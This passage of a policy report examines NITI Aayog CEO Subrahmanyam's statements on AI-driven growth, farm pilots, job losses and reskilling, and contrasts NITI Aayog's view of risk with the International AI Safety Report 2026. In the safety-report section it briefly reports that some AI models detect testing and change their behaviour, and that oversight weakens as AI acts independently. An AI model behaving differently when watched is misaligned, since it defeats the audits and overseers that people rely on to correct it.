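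Nearly half of these workers are in farming. Subrahmanyam also wrote the foreword to NITI Aayog's plan for that sector, *Reimagining Agriculture* (2025). He wrote that AI, drones and satellite images could help farmers use less water, fertiliser and labour while raising yields and incomes. At the launch, he said that "No two farmers in India are the same" and argued for different tools for smallholders and commercial growers, according to Central Chronicle's *NITI Aayog unveils Roadmap to harness frontier technologies for transformation in agriculture*. Between 70 and 80% of farmers are in the plan's poorest group, with less than two hectares each and little technology. The plan estimates that the farm sector could triple by 2047 by growing about 5% a year, the top of its recent range.

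Its most concrete evidence is a pilot in the state of Telangana, which gave more than 7,000 chilli farmers AI-based advice, quality testing and online sales. NITI Aayog reports that in one season, yields rose by 21%, prices rose by 11% and input use fell by 9%. Together, the higher yields and prices would raise a farmer's revenue by about a third. But AI advice was only one part of the package, and better testing and access to buyers could explain much of the price increase. Weather and market conditions also affect a single season's results. The package is therefore promising, but the pilot does not show how much AI would add to farm output across India.

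## Job losses, obstacles and harms in his account of AI

The gains in all these plans depend on people finding useful work after AI takes over their tasks. Subrahmanyam spoke more about job losses than about any other possible danger of AI. He consistently expected India to gain jobs if it trained its workers, but between September and November 2025 he said more and more about what would happen if it didn't.

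### His statements on jobs

When he launched the AI roadmap on 15 September 2025, Subrahmanyam said that "there is certainly going to be an increase in jobs" and that he was not worried. He recalled that people had once feared computers would cause unemployment, but said that "typist jobs have not vanished" and that computers had created more jobs. The Tribune reported that he accepted that the new jobs might differ from the old ones and would require training. Informist's *AI may be double-sided sword, need to control it for good* (2025) reported that he also said India had to train its young people ahead of time to avoid risks to employment.

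Subrahmanyam promised a further report that would explain exactly how AI would create jobs. NITI Aayog released that report, *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, on 10 October, according to LatestLY's *NITI Aayog Releases Roadmap for Job Creation in AI Economy*. It was less reassuring than he had suggested. In the foreword, he wrote that India's choices today would determine whether its technology sector loses jobs by 2031 or creates new ones.

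He was blunter in his remarks about the report, saying that if India did nothing, "you are bound to lose jobs", according to Rediff's *AI Threat* (2025). He said that one large IT company had cut nearly 20,000 jobs in a quarter and that at some colleges 60% of the class had left without a job offer. He estimated that two million technology jobs probably support another 20 to 30 million people. At that ratio, the whole sector would support 80 to 120 million, so he was probably speaking loosely.

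On 5 November, at a skills summit in Bengaluru, he said AI would "remove roles, not jobs". He expected it to displace about four million positions and create six million, but said the outcome depended "entirely on how fast we reskill and redeploy our people" (People Matters, *India's education system is failing its youth, warns NITI Aayog CEO*). He also said that only 4% of India's workers were skilled, compared with 80–90% around the world (Kannan 2025, *AI not going to remove jobs, it will create new tasks*).

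The distinction between roles and jobs is also less reassuring for junior workers. The jobs roadmap gives the example of a junior software tester who designs and runs test cases, which AI can now do. The occupation survives because senior testers also analyse what a client needs and track defects, but the junior tester loses her job unless her employer moves her into more senior work.

In a message in NITI Aayog's January newsletter, *NITI Sandhan* (2026), Subrahmanyam again presented large-scale reskilling as the way to limit workforce disruption. This was the latest of his statements found for this report.

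### How many jobs India could lose or gain

The Frontier Tech Hub produced the jobs roadmap with the consultancy BCG and NASSCOM, the technology industry's trade association. The roadmap gives two scenarios for 2031. Its technology figures include technology staff in other industries.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031 if India fails to adapt | 2031 if it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
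| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The technology figures depend largely on two growth rates. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year and the price clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5–8%, partly because AI makes each worker more productive. The workforce grows only if the industry grows faster than the price per worker. If the industry grows by 3% a year, the technology workforce would shrink to between 5.3 and 6.6 million over eight years. At 9%, it would expand to between 8.3 and 10.5 million.

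The optimistic scenario looks hard to reach on these assumptions. At the 5–7% growth that the Frontier Tech Hub expects on the present course, the workforce would be 6.2 to 9 million. The middle of that range is about the size of the 2023 workforce.

NITI Aayog is also inconsistent about how many jobs India could gain. The main text of the jobs roadmap says technology could add two million jobs, but Debjani Ghosh of the Frontier Tech Hub writes "up to 4 million" in a second foreword. Four million is the difference between the two technology scenarios, so her figure may count avoided losses as new jobs. Subrahmanyam's November figures also give a net gain of two million, but the jobs roadmap has no separate totals for jobs displaced and jobs created.

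Technology and customer service together employ less than 2% of India's workers. The growth that the AI roadmap expects from AI adoption implies much wider displacement. To make the economy 8–9% larger by redeploying displaced workers, AI would have to take over a similar share of existing work, equivalent to the work of roughly 40–50 million people if the effect is spread evenly, or 25–30 million if farming is unaffected. Subrahmanyam's figure of four million displaced jobs may be reasonable for the technology sector, but it is much too low for the whole economy if AI produces the growth he expected.

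His main answer to job losses was the AI Talent Mission that the jobs roadmap proposes. The mission would teach AI from school onwards, retrain current workers, and attract researchers from abroad with grants and a special visa. It would also work with the existing IndiaAI Mission to provide open datasets and shared computing power. NITI Aayog wants one body in charge because ministries now run separate, overlapping training schemes.

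The jobs roadmap cites forecasts that Indian employers would need 1.25 million AI specialists in 2026, while supply met only about half of demand in 2024 and was growing more slowly. On those figures, about 700,000 positions would be unfilled. But a support agent would need far more than a short course to fill one of them, and the jobs roadmap does not say how many people the mission would retrain or what it would cost. For people who lose work, the AI roadmap suggests individual learning accounts, benefits that gig workers can keep when they change jobs, and trials of wage-loss insurance.

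### Testing the computer analogy

Subrahmanyam's claim about typists is weak if taken literally, because few offices now employ people only to type. His broader point is stronger, since India's software and outsourcing industries could not exist without computers and employ far more people than typing ever did.

However, AI now threatens these same industries. Computers allowed foreign companies to send work to India, where wages were lower. If AI does the work instead, low wages matter less, and the jobs roadmap lists AI-based firms in client countries as competitors. AI could also bring work to India. Translation and accent-changing software allows Indian agents to serve customers who previously needed local staff, and NITI Aayog reports that leading customer-service firms are already moving jobs to India for this reason. The analogy holds only if the work AI brings to India, together with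 demand for new services, outweighs the work it takes away.

Entry-level jobs are another weak point. India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026). Many engineers learn their trade through junior coding and testing, whereas typing jobs rarely led to programming. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, has warned that AI could eliminate the entry-level jobs that served as apprenticeships, according to Prokerala's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026). Even where junior jobs survive, AI could change the work, according to an IIT Madras white paper described in Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). Cognizant India's chairman, Rajesh Varrier, emphasises this kind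 of change over job losses in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026).

The best defence of the analogy is that nobody could have listed in advance the jobs that computers would create. If AI makes software much cheaper, people may want much more of it. In *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports that N. R. Narayana Murthy, the founder of the IT company Infosys, sees unmet demand for modernising old computer systems and for affordable AI in healthcare, education, farming and small businesses. The government's Economic Survey also found no mass job losses by January 2026 but warned against complacency, according to Storyboard18's *AI has yet to trigger mass job losses, says Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026).

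New jobs are appearing, but not yet fast enough. India has added 311,000 AI-related jobs since 2023, LinkedIn's country head said in Business Today's *India added 311,000 AI related jobs since 2023* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 a year. To reach ten million technology workers by 2031, India would have to add a net 250,000–310,000 a year from 2023. The analogy gives some reason for optimism about total jobs in the long run, but very little about the next five years or about whether displaced workers will get the new jobs.

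### What the AI roadmap counts as a risk

Subrahmanyam's foreword to the AI roadmap mentions no risks. His staff list them in tables of "key risks" for each industry. NITI Aayog says the risks in the banking table "could impede adoption", and most entries across the tables are obstacles of this kind, such as old bank software, poor data, scarce computing power and a shortage of engineers.

Only about five of the 30 entries involve possible harm to customers or the public. They cover privacy in lending, errors by bank staff using AI agents, the use of people's genetic data, a major hack of connected vehicles, and faulty predictions by the AI that designs car parts. Even in these, NITI Aayog mostly describes damage to business. It warns that a vehicle hack could "crash consumer trust" and that a design error could lead to global recalls, but does not mention injuries in either case.

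Treating risks as obstacles to adoption misses any harm that does not slow it. A lending model that wrongly rejects borrowers from one community could still be cheap, profitable and popular with banks. Nobody would notice the problem by tracking how fast banks adopt AI.

The banking chapter partly makes up for this with a separate list of safeguards. NITI Aayog proposes requiring banks to ensure fair outcomes, tell customers when they use AI, and provide accessible ways to complain. Banks would check for AI risks before approving a product and keep monitoring it afterwards. They would regularly run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system fail, and practise switching to backup systems. Independent auditors would examine high-risk systems. Banks could report incidents in good faith so that the sector could learn from them.

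These measures would catch many harms that the risk table leaves out. The chapters on manufacturing and drugs propose nothing comparable, though the vehicles chapter recommends international AI safety standards and a centre to test and certify AI models. Banking may be further ahead because, as Informist reported, a committee set up by the central bank had published 26 recommendations on responsible AI a month earlier.

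NITI Aayog had taken a broader view of AI's dangers before Subrahmanyam's term. In 2021 it published two papers on responsible AI that examined potential harms and proposed ethical principles based on constitutional rights, according to ORF's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIForAll*. In February 2023, the month he took over, NITI Aayog member V. K. Saraswat said many people overlook AI risks such as weapons proliferation, bias and opaque systems, Business Standard reported.

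### The risk-focused framing

People who frame AI in terms of risk start from the harms it may cause and ask what safeguards are needed. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned the report series at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full control over its content.

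The safety report divides risks into three groups, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, manipulation, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to a possible loss of human control over AI. Systemic risks are wider effects on society, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

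| | AI roadmap | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | How can AI raise India's growth to 8%? | What harm could AI do, and how well do safeguards work? |
| Meaning of risk | Mostly anything that could slow adoption | Harm from misuse, malfunction or effects on society |
| Evidence | Economic models and industry forecasts to 2035 | Research on AI's capabilities, harms and safeguards |
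| Policy | Data, computing power, training and some safeguards | Evidence for policymakers, without specific recommendations |

Some of the harms in the safety report are already happening. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals can buy ready-made AI tools that make cyberattacks easier, and some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Such changes during testing weaken the case for relying on audits alone, including those NITI Aayog proposes for banks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that human oversight becomes harder as AI systems act more independently, and that safeguards remain inadequate for many high-stakes uses.

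Evidence about the most severe risks is less direct. The *International AI safety report 2026* treats AI's progress to 2030 as uncertain and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report can help a government decide which dangers to prepare for, but it does not compare them with the income that faster adoption might bring. The AI roadmap estimates AI's benefits in dollars but gives no figure for most of the possible harm to the public.

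The two are closer on jobs than their starting points suggest. The safety report found that AI agents were complementing workers more than replacing them, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, though agents have improved since the report came out in February 2026. It also found early signs that total employment might not fall even as demand for entry-level creative workers declined, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

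Subrahmanyam said little about the other risks in the safety report. A short search found only one statement by him on regulation, and it was about financial technology. At a conference on 7 October 2025, he warned against regulating so heavily "that innovation happens elsewhere", according to Rediff's *Niti Aayog CEO* (2025). He wanted regulators to test new products in controlled trials and to set rules for each activity, such as lending, instead of for each type of institution. That approach could suit AI in banking, but it would be harder to apply to dangers that span several industries.

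The search found no statement by him on AI misuse or loss of human control, but this does not show that he dismissed those risks. Most of the remarks found come from events about growth, skills or finance, where he may have had little reason to raise them.

### Where the Indian government stands

Other parts of the Indian government have taken positions between these two approaches. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, favour innovation over restraint and rely mainly on existing laws. But they also call for a national database of AI incidents and a role for an AI safety institute, so they aim to measure and prevent harm even when it does not slow adoption.

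Ministers had expressed similar views at the AI roadmap's launch. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman wanted light regulation that could keep pace with the technology, and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised rules that would protect people without hindering innovation (Chitravanshi and Saha, 2025, *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech*).

Nageswaran put more emphasis on jobs. In February 2026 he said India needed a clear national commitment to "aligning technological adoption with mass employability", according to Lokmat Times' *AI outcome won't be accidental* (2026). He said AI could either support or undermine India's development, and that the outcome would "not be accidental". Like Subrahmanyam, he called for large-scale training. But he made employment a condition for adopting AI well, whereas Subrahmanyam in September had treated more jobs as a near-certain result.

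Prime Minister Modi has mostly presented AI as an opportunity. In June 2026, he told a NITI Aayog meeting of chief ministers that people needed skills for the future economy, and he called for action against cyber fraud. Malik (2026), in *PM Modi's Niti Aayog Meeting*, describes this as balancing AI's opportunities with safeguards, but the official summary, *PM chairs 11th Governing Council Meeting of NITI Aayog* (narendramodi.in, 2026), lists AI and cyber fraud as separate points. Modi was more explicit about AI's harms in February, when he called for watermarks on AI-generated content and more attention to child safety (PMINDIA, *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

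### The cost of delay and the cost of harm

The strongest argument for Subrahmanyam's emphasis on growth is that delay costs poor people income. Suppose AI adds 0.75 percentage points to annual growth, about what the adoption lever assumes, and informal workers share equally in the gain. Starting a year late would then cost a worker earning $1,800 a year about $14 every year, or nearly $7 billion a year across India's 490 million informal workers, and the loss would grow with incomes. NITI Aayog's warning about lost manufacturing output rests on similar reasoning.

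Income is only part of the case for using AI in development. AI could also give informal workers better access to healthcare, education and finance, according to PIB, the government's press office. Someone with no doctor nearby may reasonably accept an imperfect AI adviser when the alternative is no advice. A safety standard suited to places with plenty of doctors could leave that person worse off.

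Much of the growth that this argument assumes depends on displaced workers finding other jobs, so faster adoption does not guarantee it. NITI Aayog warns that people may refuse to share their financial data if banks fail to protect it, which would leave lending models without the information they need. Fraud and wrongful loan refusals would also hurt people with little savings most.

The argument against delay therefore applies much more strongly to a general slowdown in adoption than to particular safeguards. Auditing a lending model might delay it by a few weeks, while a faulty model could keep creditworthy borrowers from getting loans for years.
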